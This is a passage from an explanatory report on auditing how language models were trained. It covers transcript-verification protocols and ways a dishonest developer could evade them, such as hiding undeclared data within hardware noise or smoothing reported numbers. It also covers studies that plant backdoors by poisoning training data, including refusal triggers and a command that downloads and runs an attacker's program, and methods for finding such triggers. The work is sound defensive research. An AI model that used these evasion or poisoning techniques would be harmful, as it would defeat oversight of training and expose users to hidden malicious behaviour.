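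A third use is to estimate the largest share of declared examples that the developer could have left out. The auditor finds the value that a tenth of validation jumps fall below, then counts how many of the segment's declared examples have jumps below it. Skipped examples should behave like validation examples, so about a tenth of them will fall below it too. If 1% of the declared examples do, then at most about 10% were skipped (1% ÷ 10%). This is only an upper limit, so a high result doesn't prove that anything is missing, and Choi and colleagues treat it as a reason to retrain the segment.

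All of these tests cover only declared data, so undeclared additions need a different check.

### A seed that depends on the data

To protect the uniqueness condition, the developer must settle on its dataset before it knows either the starting weights or the order of the examples. A developer that can choose its starting weights might choose them to suit a false transcript. If it knows the weights at some point in training, it may also be able to construct examples that push them in a direction it wants.

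Choi and colleagues do this by calculating the random seed from the dataset:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand )

H is a public hash function, d₁ to d_a are the training examples, and ∘ joins the pieces end to end. The last piece, s_rand, is a 32-bit number that the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public random-number generators then turn s into the starting weights and the order of the examples. The last examples in that order become the validation set, so the developer can't choose those either.

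A hash changes unpredictably whenever its input changes. If the developer alters one letter in one example, that example gets a new hash, which produces a new seed, and that seed puts the entire dataset in an unrelated order. The developer can't work backwards from an order to a dataset, so it can only find an altered dataset with a similar order by trial and error.

Suppose the museum's developer trains its chatbot on 1,000,300 pairs and later deletes the 300 about the teapot from the declared dataset. An auditor who calculates the seed from the remaining million gets different starting weights and a different data order, and neither fits the saved checkpoints. The auditor can do this without reading the pairs, because the seed depends only on their hashes. But this check misses any pairs that the developer trained on but left out of the dataset when first calculating the seed. Choi and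 colleagues class these as added data and rely on segment retraining to detect them.

No one has fully proved that the seed guarantees uniqueness. Choi and colleagues offer an informal argument based on the symmetry of neural networks. Units within a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network does. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible arrangements, and a random start is equally likely to lead to any of them. If these arrangements lie far apart in the space of possible weights, a developer would have to try an impossible number of seeds to end near one particular set of weights. The argument depends on the arrangements being far apart. In a simple linear model, every start leads to roughly the same weights, so the protection fails. Choi and colleagues think that ordinary neural networks are different, but leave the exact conditions to future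 work.

### Experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia

For their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 124 million parameters (weights). They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, slightly less than one pass through the dataset. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments. They also examined Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, which the research group EleutherAI had published with their checkpoints and the exact order of their training data.

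In the GPT-2 run, the average memorisation score for each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint directly after that segment. When the team compared the checkpoints with a different random data order, the pattern disappeared. The effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for audits of much larger systems. The effect faded towards the end of training, when the learning rate was low. In the last checkpoints of the 70-million-parameter model, the scores for recent data and validation data largely overlapped, but the 1-billion-parameter model still showed a clear difference.

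The team then tested four kinds of false transcript.

- Some transcripts joined two separate runs and presented them as one. The weights jumped abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no lasting memory of data from before it.
- Some contained checkpoints that did not come from training at all. Their validation losses could look normal, but the expected memorisation of recent data was missing. A 1% sample of the data was enough to show this.
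- Some claimed more data than the model had used. The memorisation test could distinguish an honest segment from one with even 5% of its examples missing. For the smallest Pythia model, however, its upper limit was too loose to be useful.
- Some left out data that the model had used. The memorisation test found nothing, but the affected segment had an unusually large change in its weights, and retraining it gave a result further from the reported checkpoint than hardware noise could explain.

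In the undeclared-data tests on GPT-2, the team added either 50% more web text or 5% computer code to a single segment. On the smallest Pythia model, retraining also detected an addition of about 3%. Even 5% of a GPT-2 segment is roughly 25 million tokens, so these results don't extend to small additions.

The new tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. For each segment, the auditor calculates the loss on four small batches, each equal to 1% of the segment's data, and calculating a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same example (4 × 1% × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%). Each segment that the auditor also retrains adds about 5.6% of the original computation if there are 18 equal segments. With the 144 checkpoints available for a Pythia model, it would add about 0.7%, but the developer would have to store many more copies of the weights.

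In the full procedure, the auditor confirms that the last checkpoint is the model under examination, recalculates the seed and checks the starting weights. The auditor then runs the low-compute tests on every segment. Finally, the auditor retrains the suspicious segments and some random ones, in case the developer cheated evenly throughout the run so that no segment stands out.

Choi and colleagues say that their procedure detects every practical attack published against Proof-of-Learning by 2023, but that it is not provably secure. The procedure might miss misreported settings, or combinations of attacks that it can detect separately. Baker and colleagues list further conditions that an auditor could impose, such as requiring the model's performance to improve with training computation in the usual way, but they say nobody yet knows which set of conditions would be enough.

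### Cheaper and stricter checks

More recent work has tried to make it harder to hide cheating within hardware noise, and to reduce the storage needed for checkpoints, which can take terabytes each for a large model. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied the case of a company that hires an outside provider to fine-tune a model and wants to check that the provider followed instructions. They first run the declared training honestly on different chips to measure how much the results vary. Later, they reject any segment whose result varies by more than that.

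They compare gradients, the directions and sizes of change that training calculates at each step, instead of weights. Some common operations shrink unusual gradients before they reach the weights, which can hide a deviation. They also replace the single distance between two results with a profile of many percentiles, because a single distance averages over millions of numbers and may barely move when a few of them change a lot.

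Su and colleagues tested language, vision and image-generation models on ten GPUs. The method wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest checks when the training setup stayed the same, and at most 1.1% when they reused its limits in a different setup. It rejected every deviation they tried, including skipped data, lower-precision arithmetic and an attack designed to stay within its limits. That attack got past Proof-of-Learning, Proof-of-Training-Data and a third earlier method in at least one setting each, so the 2023 tests no longer cover all known attacks.

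The checks on the language model Qwen3 added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the honest runs used to set the limits. The provider could store evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step, which cut storage by a factor of 1,996. The team reports that the method adds 4.75 times less computation than one that forces exact repetition. But it aims to detect only deviations that show up in the gradients, and it doesn't cover tampering with the saved running averages. It also depends on an honest initial calibration and a committee of auditors with an honest majority.

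Liu and Sharma instead build the record during training. After every step, their system fingerprints the weights, the optimizer's running averages and the batch of data, and adds the fingerprints to a signed chain in which each entry depends on the one before. It also repeats randomly selected steps immediately. It can discard the full weights from the other steps, so the developer doesn't have to store a checkpoint for each one.

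The fingerprint has to be quick to calculate but hard to fool. For each matrix of weights θ, the system calculates

r = θQ, where QᵀQ = I

and then hashes r. Q is a fixed random matrix with fewer columns than rows, so r is much smaller than θ. Multiplying by Q loses information, which means that some changes to θ leave r the same. But with a random Q, those changes cannot be confined to a few weights. If Q has 1,000 rows and 100 columns, a change that leaves r untouched must alter at least 101 weights in every row of θ that it affects. Liu and Sharma argue that such a widespread change is easier to catch by repeating steps.

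The protection that repetition gives depends on how many steps are false. If the system repeats each step with probability p, the chance that it repeats none of k false steps is (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, that chance is about 5% for 300 false steps and 90% for 10.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, including runs spread over several machines. At 2.02 billion parameters, training with the system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as training without it. Because the chain includes hashes of the data, an auditor who already suspects a particular example can later check whether it was used in training.

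The system runs on the developer's own machines, so its security depends on deliberately obscured software that signs the chain. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate this software. That may be reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models, one of their intended uses, but a company or state with a valuable secret would try much harder to break it. Signing the record in secure hardware could help, though the auditor would then have to trust whoever makes the chips.

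### Cryptographic proofs of training

Cryptography could in principle remove the need to repeat the training computation. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs. If the proof covered every training step, the developer could not hide a deviation within a permitted tolerance or add undeclared data between steps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge version of Proof-of-Training-Transcript as the ideal.

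For now, such proofs are too slow for large models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is much harder than proving a single use of a finished model, because training takes far more computation, each step depends on the last, and many steps involve randomness. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that takes just under a second to prove each update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a 2-billion-parameter model would need about three minutes per update, and the proofs alone would take about six weeks for a run of 18,000 updates. The largest current models are hundreds of times bigger than that.

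Some of this research is aimed at auditing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can later ask the developer to run a calculation on the data and prove that the result is correct. Confidential-PROFITT proves that a developer followed fairness rules in training, but it works only for decision trees, which are far simpler than neural networks. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes proofs for language models that also tie the training to the origin of the data. Fine-tuning is more realistic to prove than the original training because it usually takes much less computation.

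Even a fast and perfect proof would not solve the uniqueness problem. It would show that a certain computation leads to the weights, but a developer might have designed that computation to reach weights it already had. The auditor would still need rules about the starting point and the order of the data, such as a requirement that the seed be calculated from the dataset.

### Training on data that does not exist yet

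The seed method requires a complete dataset before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains the model on answers it has just produced and a scoring system has rated. The data for step 5,000 depends on the weights at step 4,999, so nobody can hash it in advance. Choi and colleagues say that their protocol doesn't apply to this kind of training, and Shavit found no obvious way to extend the related idea of committing to the data at the start. This gap is serious because developers use reinforcement learning to shape how chatbots behave, and someone could insert a backdoor at that stage.

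Choi and colleagues' solution for data that arrives in large instalments is to have the developer calculate a new seed for each instalment before training on it. This works if every instalment is too big for the developer to try every possible order of its data. But calculating a seed for each batch of reinforcement-learning data wouldn't restore the protection. The developer already knows the current weights when it collects the model's answers, so it could tailor the batch to them, which is one of the main things the seed was meant to prevent.

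An auditor can still retrain a segment to check whether the recorded answers and rewards lead from one checkpoint to the next. In principle, Liu and Sharma's chain could also record each batch as the developer uses it. Neither method would show that the model wrote those answers or that the scoring system gave those rewards.

Baker and colleagues propose that developers account for synthetic data by giving the auditor the program that generated it. In reinforcement learning, the auditor could load a checkpoint, run that program and check whether it produces similar answers and rewards. Baker and colleagues expect that hardware randomness can be controlled with little overhead when a model is only producing answers, which would make the comparison easier. They warn that someone could write the program to produce malicious data, so the auditor would also have to examine its code. They report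 no experiments, and there appears to be no published test of the idea on a reinforcement-learning run.

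## Can repeating the training steps expose a backdoor?

Repeating training steps can expose a backdoor only if the backdoor came from something the transcript leaves out and the auditor repeats the right steps. Even then, the method from the last section usually fails. Choi and colleagues say that it misses small additions of data and small changes to the weights, and someone could use either to insert a backdoor. They write that a check that takes much less computation than training is almost certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples.

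### Why small additions slip through

The memorisation test works only on examples that the auditor has. If the museum's developer deletes the 300 teapot pairs from the declared data, the auditor cannot test them. An auditor who already suspected the phrase "purple teapot" could write some pairs and test those, but typing the phrase into the chatbot would be simpler.

Segment retraining can reveal undeclared data even if the auditor has no copy of it, because the data still changes the weights. But the change has to be big enough to notice. Each segment of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run contained about 490 million tokens. If a teapot pair is 50 tokens long, all 300 pairs come to 15,000 tokens, or 0.003% of a segment that size. The smallest addition the team detected, in a smaller model, was about 3% of a segment, a share a thousand times larger.

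The auditor also has to choose the right segment to repeat. Adding a lot of undeclared data makes the weights move unusually far, so the auditor can see where to look. However, a developer can hide this by skipping about as many declared examples as it secretly adds. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could also temporarily lower the learning rate without reporting it, though they didn't test whether this would harm the training. They conclude that their defences would not detect a modest amount of data added to a few segments.

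Someone with access to the checkpoints might not need poisoned examples, because they could edit the weights directly. Repeating the segment of training would reveal a large edit, but if the edit is smaller than the usual difference between two honest repetitions, the auditor can't tell it from hardware noise.

### The odds of repeating the right segment

Suppose that a fraction f of the segments contains undeclared data, and the auditor retrains q segments chosen at random. The chance of retraining at least one of the affected segments is about

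P = 1 − (1 − f)^q

If a tenth of the segments are affected, an auditor who retrains ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of including at least one affected segment. Retraining 22 raises the chance to 90%. If only one segment in 1,000 is affected, retraining ten gives a 1% chance of including it.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, compared this formula with measurements on three kinds of small network of at most about 500,000 parameters. In one test, a dishonest researcher skipped the last 10% of the training and invented the record for it. The checker then repeated ten random segments. The formula predicts that up to 35% of such runs would escape detection, and between 31% and 49% did, depending on the network. The highest figure was mostly due to chance, because the random segments happened to miss the invented part more often than expected. When the researcher skipped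 half of the training, every false record failed the check.

These results are encouraging for catching a developer who fakes much of a run, but a backdoor may affect only one segment. The auditor's chance of including that segment equals the share of the run that the auditor repeats, which was between 1.5% and 12% for Nguyen and colleagues' networks. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) calculate in *ReplayAudit* that an auditor would have to sample 180 of 200 steps for a 90% chance of picking a single bad one.

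If the auditor can repeat only a fixed number of steps, cutting the run into shorter segments doesn't improve the chance of including a particular bad step. Ten segments of 1,000 steps cover as much of the run as 100 segments of 100 steps.

An auditor could do better than random sampling if bad steps looked unusual. Xia and colleagues tested this on a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning, in which the company doing the work reports the loss and the size of the weight change at every step. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these numbers are and takes most of the sample from the top 15%. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, they planted five faults in each of several 200-step runs. When the fault was a learning rate four times too high, the top 15% contained nine of the 15 faulty steps across three runs. The auditor then needed 19 samples for a 90% chance of picking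 a faulty step, compared with 74 for purely random sampling. When the fault was a skipped update, the top 15% contained only one of the 15 faulty steps, and in two of the three runs the auditor needed 92 samples, more than with random sampling.

It isn't clear which of these faults a poisoned batch would resemble. Xia and colleagues' calculations for poisoned batches don't show this, because they use simulated numbers that make the bad steps stand out. The company also writes the reports itself. When the team replaced the numbers for the faulty steps with smoother ones, none of those steps ranked in the top 15%, and the auditor again needed 92 samples.

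All of these odds hold only if the developer can't predict which steps the auditor will repeat. Xia and colleagues have the company seal its records before anyone draws the random sample. Nguyen and colleagues planned to draw segments after each pass through the data, but they point out that a developer who sees the last draw early knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. They suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so that the developer can't use earlier draws to predict later ones.

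### Changes smaller than the noise

Even if the auditor picks the affected segment, retraining exposes the tampering only if the result differs from the reported checkpoint by more than honest runs differ from each other. In the last section's example, two honest runs ended 2 units apart, a normalised distance of 0.02. An auditor who wants to avoid false accusations might set the limit at 0.03. If a few undeclared examples shift the developer's checkpoint by 1 unit in an unrelated direction, the gap grows from 2 units to about 2.2 (the square root of 2² + 1²). That is a normalised distance of about 0.022, so the segment passes.

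This happened in one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests. By chance, the checker drew the segment in which the dishonest researcher had stopped training, so only 35 of its 50 steps were genuine and the rest were missing. The error was 0.58, below that network's limit of 0.65, so the segment passed. The limit was that high because the network's operations vary a lot between repetitions on the same chip. Leaving out 15 of 50 steps is a far cruder change than adding a few examples.

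Spreading the backdoor's training pairs across more segments makes an auditor more likely to retrain an affected segment, but makes the change in each segment harder to distinguish from noise. Suppose the museum's run has 1,000 segments of about 1,000 pairs each, and the auditor retrains ten. If all 300 teapot pairs are in one segment, they should change its result noticeably, but the auditor has a 1% chance of choosing it. If 100 segments contain three teapot pairs each, the chance of choosing at least one rises to 65%, but the auditor then has to detect the effect of three extra pairs among about 1,000.

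Xia and colleagues warn that when a check accepts any result within a certain distance, a dishonest developer can use a little of that allowance in every segment and gradually steer the model. The auditor should also confirm that each segment starts from exactly the weights the previous one ended with. Otherwise, someone could change the weights between segments, and every segment would still pass. Nguyen and colleagues note that comparing hashes of the checkpoints is enough, so this check adds almost no computation.

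### Proof-of-Training-Steps

Seddik and colleagues designed Proof-of-Training-Steps specifically to detect backdoors. They avoid the sampling problem by checking every step, and reduce the computation by repeating only part of each one. They intend the method for a supervisor checking an engineer's work inside a company.

The engineer and the supervisor start from the same weights, W(t). The engineer trains on one batch, then hands over the new weights along with the batch and settings that he claims to have used. The supervisor repeats the step with the declared batch but updates only the last part of the network, starting with the language-modelling head, the layer that turns the model's internal activity into a score for each possible next token. The step passes if

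‖W_v(t+1) − W_p(t+1)‖ < ε

where W_v and W_p are the supervisor's and the engineer's versions of those last layers. The supervisor sets ε by repeating training several times and measuring how much honest results vary.

This works for a single step because training calculates the changes to the last layers first. Those changes depend on the batch and the weights at the start of the step, not on how the earlier layers will change. The supervisor still has to pass the batch through the whole network, but can skip most of the update calculations. In the best case, Falcon3-1B, checking a step was about three times as fast as training it.

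Seddik and colleagues tried the method on four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They planted two behaviours by poisoning part of a single batch. One was refusing legitimate requests that contained a trigger, and the other was complying with harmful ones. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared with and without the trigger.

| Model | Refusal, 10% poisoned | Refusal, 25% poisoned | Harmful compliance, 10% poisoned | Harmful compliance, 25% poisoned |
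|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56% / 8% | 88% / 32% | 18% / 15% | 20% / 17% |
| Falcon3-1B | 43% / 11% | 70% / 15% | 2% / 1% | 4% / 2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16% / 6% | 69% / 22% | 5% / 6% | 14% / 14% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25% / 9% | 84% / 46% | 5% / 4% | 5% / 5% |

One poisoned step was often enough to plant the refusals, although results varied widely between runs. At these poisoning rates, one step barely planted the harmful compliance, and the trigger had little effect on that compliance.

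To measure detection, Seddik and colleagues took the distance between the supervisor's weights and a dishonest engineer's, and divided it by the same distance for an honest engineer. The ratio would be close to 1 if the first engineer were honest too. When 10% of the batch was poisoned but declared clean, the ratio was clearly higher in every model except Llama-3.2-1B, and it rose further with more poison.

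When the supervisor checked only Llama's language-modelling head, the ratio didn't shift until half of the batch was poisoned. This is a serious exception because the refusal backdoor worked best in Llama at low poisoning rates. At 25% poisoning, Llama refused 88% of triggered requests, but checking only the head showed no clear sign of a problem. Checking up to five more layers made the poison easier to detect but took more computation.

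The team also tested an engineer who reports one step but secretly runs up to three more on poisoned data. The method detected this every time in Qwen2.5-0.5B. With three hidden steps, the weights ended more than three times as far from the supervisor's as they did after a single poisoned step. The share of poison in the hidden batches made little difference to the method, so it was probably detecting the extra training itself.

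These tests are easier than detecting a realistic attack because Seddik and colleagues poisoned at least 10% of a batch, which is a high rate. If the museum's developer shuffles the 300 teapot pairs into a million others and trains on batches of 100, almost every affected batch will contain just one of them, or 1% of the batch. Seddik and colleagues don't show that their method would detect poisoning at that rate.

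The method has other limits:

- The supervisor needs the same hardware as the engineer, because a different chip would add differences of its own.
- The experiments cover only the fine-tuning of small models. Seddik and colleagues say that larger models, pre-training and reinforcement learning still need testing.
- The supervisor has to check after every step. When the team tried checking up to four steps at once on Llama, detection got worse as the number of steps grew. The supervisor's copy of the earlier layers stays fixed while the engineer's changes, so even honest results drift apart.
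- The comparison covers only the last layers. Someone who trained those honestly but altered an earlier layer by hand would pass that step.
- It doesn't suit LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the language-modelling head alone.

Checking every step this way takes about a third as much computation as the training, compared with 1.3% for Choi and colleagues' low-compute tests. Seddik and colleagues suggest checking random steps to save computation, but that brings back the sampling problem.

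### Repeating steps exactly

No one seems to have independently replicated Proof-of-Training-Steps, but several groups have worked on other ways to check individual steps. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system, AFTUNE, that divides the model into blocks of layers and records what passes between them during training. The auditor can then check any range of layers and steps, including the early layers that Seddik and colleagues leave out.

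A more important change is to remove the hardware noise. If an honest repetition gives the same weights down to the last bit, the auditor doesn't need a tolerance, and a single undeclared example should produce a visible mismatch. Xia and colleagues do this with software settings that force the chip's operations to be repeatable. They repeated 2,100 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every number matched. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the whole recording system made training 13% to 50% slower, depending on the length of the texts. The auditor needs the same type of chip and the same software as the original run.

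The team also tested a full audit on a 100-step run with three planted faults: a false loss, a false weight-change size, and a skipped update. The auditor picked ten steps at random and rejected the run at step 35, where the company had reported a weight change of zero but repeating the step gave 0.085. Separate checks aimed at the other two faults caught them too. The system also rejected a run on a smaller model in which someone had swapped a batch of data. Of the team's tests, this is the closest to an insider training on one batch and reporting another.

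Exact repetition solves the noise problem but not the sampling problem. The company Gensyn has tried to solve both. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained so that anyone can repeat any step of its pre-training and get identical results. The training software adds numbers in the same order on every machine and generates random numbers independently of the chip. An auditor can therefore check a step from a large cluster on a single ordinary machine, such as a laptop with an Apple processor. Gensyn published the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for each step.

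Many auditors can divide the training steps among themselves, but they need to coordinate. The model trained on 400 billion tokens, or roughly 85,000 steps at its main batch size. If volunteers chose steps at random, 85,000 checks would leave about 37% of the steps unchecked because others would be checked more than once.

If auditors did cover every training step, they would detect any undeclared data. Donaghy and colleagues say that earlier methods could miss a backdoor because a few examples may be enough to plant one, and that theirs is the first method able to detect backdoors from undisclosed data. The claim is plausible for a run that auditors have fully covered, although the team doesn't report planting a backdoor to test it. Training took about five times as long as it would have with ordinary optimised software, and the team could train on only a tenth of the data used for a comparable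 open model, OLMo 2 1B. A company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run is unlikely to accept such a slowdown voluntarily.

### Poison in the declared data

All of these methods test whether the developer followed its declared recipe, not whether the recipe was safe. If the museum's developer lists the 300 teapot pairs in the transcript, every step will pass. The ratio in Seddik and colleagues' test would be close to 1, and exact repetition would reproduce every bit.

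| What happened | What repeating the steps shows |
|---|---|
| An insider trains on a poisoned batch and reports a clean one | A mismatch, if the auditor repeats that step and the change exceeds the tolerance |
| A developer runs extra steps on undeclared data | A mismatch, under the same conditions |
| An outsider's poisoned text gets into the dataset, and the developer logs it | A match |
| An insider poisons the dataset before the company records it | A match |

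Xia and colleagues state this limit explicitly. Their list of threats includes tampering with training steps, training on undeclared data and rewriting the record, but excludes harmful data that the company has declared. Choi and colleagues list possible uses for transcripts, and for backdoors they define success as a test that reliably finds them "through code or data audits".

After an exact audit, an auditor can be certain which text the model trained on without knowing what is in it. OPEN-1B's 400 billion training tokens are roughly 300 billion words, and one person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need more than 2,000 years to read them. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far, at least for backdoors, when they say that an exact audit lets people be absolutely certain which biases a model may have.

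## What can the training data reveal about a trigger?

If the transcript has passed every test and the auditor can rule out undeclared data, any examples that taught the model its backdoor are in a file the auditor can open. But the auditor doesn't know what the trigger looks like or what behaviour it sets off, and the file may hold hundreds of millions of documents.

### How many poisoned documents there are to find

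*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%, in which case a random sample of 10,000 documents would be equally likely to include poison however large the corpus was. If the number of poisoned documents stays the same instead, the sample is less likely to include any as the corpus grows.

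The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. They trained three models for every setup, 72 in total.

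The backdoor was meant to make models produce gibberish after a short trigger. Each poisoned document had an ordinary opening, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The team had the models continue 300 ordinary texts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the results. Text was visibly garbled once perplexity rose by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the backdoor didn't work reliably in any of them.

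The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. They make up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, or one token in about 620,000. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, they would be one token in 36 million.

Reading a random sample is a poor way to search for poisoned documents. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, an auditor who reads 10,000 has a 2.5% chance of seeing even one. A 1-billion-parameter language model could read the whole corpus with roughly 2.6% of the computation needed to train a 13-billion-parameter model on it. But if the model wrongly flagged one document in 1,000, the auditor would have to sort through 100,000 false alarms to find the 250.

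Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

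The figure of 250 isn't an established general threshold. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that producing gibberish is much simpler than behaviours such as stealing data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than leading ones. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and the language switch slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text.

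Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and a full training process. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer's command line. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts containing one kind of trigger and 10.5% of prompts containing another. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure for the second trigger was 1.4%.

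So ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish left only a faint version of this behaviour. An auditor looking for a serious backdoor that survives post-training may have more than 250 documents to find, though nobody has measured the number for a leading model. It is also unclear how model size affects poisoning. Hu and colleagues' attack became stronger in larger models. But when Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over its rival in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, larger models kept less of it after instruction training. A 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, and a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%.

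### Counting phrases

The simplest search for a trigger requires only the training data. The auditor splits each example into an input and an output, such as a question and its answer in chat data, or a phrase and the words that follow it in web text. The auditor then sorts the outputs into types and records how common each type is. For every phrase, a program counts the examples that contain it and how many of those have each type of output. It then ranks the phrases by how unlikely these counts would be if phrase and output type were unrelated.

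Imagine a corpus of 100 million documents in which a certain phrase occurs 250 times. In 240 of those documents it comes with a type of output that normally appears in one document in 10,000. If the two were unrelated, the expected number of matches would be 250 × 0.0001 = 0.025. The probability of getting at least 240 is

P ≈ C(250, 240) × (10⁻⁴)²⁴⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹⁴³

where C(250, 240) is the number of ways to choose which 240 of the 250 documents match. A program that checks ten billion phrases will find some odd pairings by luck, so the auditor multiplies the result by ten billion. That still leaves 2 × 10⁻⁹³³. Far fewer documents would be enough to rule out luck. If a phrase occurred only three times, always with this output, the probability would be 10⁻¹², or 1% after the same correction.

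The harder problem is that many ordinary phrases also occur reliably with particular answers. If the museum closes on Mondays, "Monday" will occur with the answer "closed" about as reliably as "purple teapot" does. A person can easily dismiss "Monday", but a web corpus may contain millions of such pairs, including product names, legal notices and website templates. Counting gives the auditor a ranked list of phrases to investigate, but a real trigger may be far down the list.

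The method works very well for text classifiers, which have only a few possible outputs. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, ranked words and grammatical patterns by how strongly they were associated with each label and removed the examples that contained the most suspicious ones. They report a near-perfect defence against triggers that consist of inserted words. A chatbot's answers are harder to sort into types. For example, no two of the random outputs in Souly and colleagues' work are alike, so the auditor would have to think of grouping them as "gibberish" before counting could reveal the trigger.

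Hu and colleagues' more successful trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which can easily occur in a user's own request. The poisoned documents stated the connection between path and command in ordinary prose, in many styles and on many subjects. Hu and colleagues argue that this leaves filters little to detect, but every document contained the same command with the same web address. An auditor could list commands and addresses that recur across unrelated documents, then check the text before them for a trigger. This works only when the behaviour is a fixed string, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether more flexible behaviours can be planted as durably.

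Counting phrases can miss a trigger that is a style or a meaning. If the 250 poisoned documents are all written in slang but have no phrase in common, the expression "no cap" might occur in five of them and in 40,000 ordinary documents. About four of those ordinary documents would have the suspicious output anyway, so the auditor would find nine matches where four were expected. That happens by chance about 2% of the time, so the expression would not stand out among ten billion phrases.

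The auditor could still find this trigger by counting how often the suspicious output appears in documents that contain slang. If a classifier labelled a million documents as slang, about 100 of them would have that output in clean data. With the poison there would be about 350, which is 25 standard deviations too many. But the auditor has to think of slang first, and nobody has a complete list of features to count. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) lists triggers made of unusual syntax, the choice between active and passive voice, and subtle rewriting by a language model. It also describes a model that learned to respond to future events without anyone telling it the date.

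### Grouping examples by their effect inside the model

The auditor can use the model to find similarities that a search for shared phrases would miss. The auditor runs every training example through the model and records its activations in one of the later layers. A program then groups examples with similar activations, and the auditor inspects small groups whose activations differ from those of other examples with the same output. In the museum's data, questions about Mondays and questions about teapots both lead to the answer "closed", but the model probably processes them differently, so they should form separate groups.

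This takes the data, the weights and about a third as much computation as training on the same examples once.

In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) grouped examples by their gradients instead. They transformed the gradients to separate slow variation from fast variation, because poisoned and clean examples differed most clearly in that form. In fine-tuning data for open-ended question answering, the method found nearly all the poisoned examples with few false alarms. Removing those examples cut the average attack success rate to zero.

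That is an excellent result for fine-tuning data, where an insider would probably work. In a web corpus, though, a group of 250 documents would have to stand out among the many small groups that form naturally, such as posts on an obscure hobby forum. According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks*, some attackers also try to weaken the signal by using several trigger words, so that no single word is strongly connected with the output.

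### Watching how fast the loss falls

A backdoor is often easy to learn because a single feature of the input determines the output. The loss on poisoned examples may therefore fall sooner than the loss on ordinary ones. An auditor can check for this by calculating each example's loss at several checkpoints and flagging the examples whose loss drops unusually early or quickly.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea for image classifiers, and *SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to text classifiers. *SEEP* first uses training dynamics to find a few examples that are almost certainly poisoned, then searches for others with similar internal representations. This suits an auditor, who needs only a few near-certain examples to begin with.

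Calculating the loss on the whole dataset at all 18 checkpoints in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about six times as much computation as the original training (18 × ⅓). Testing a 1% sample, as they did to check the transcript, would miss most of a small set of poisoned examples. An auditor could instead compare losses on the whole dataset at two or three checkpoints, but might miss when the loss fell.

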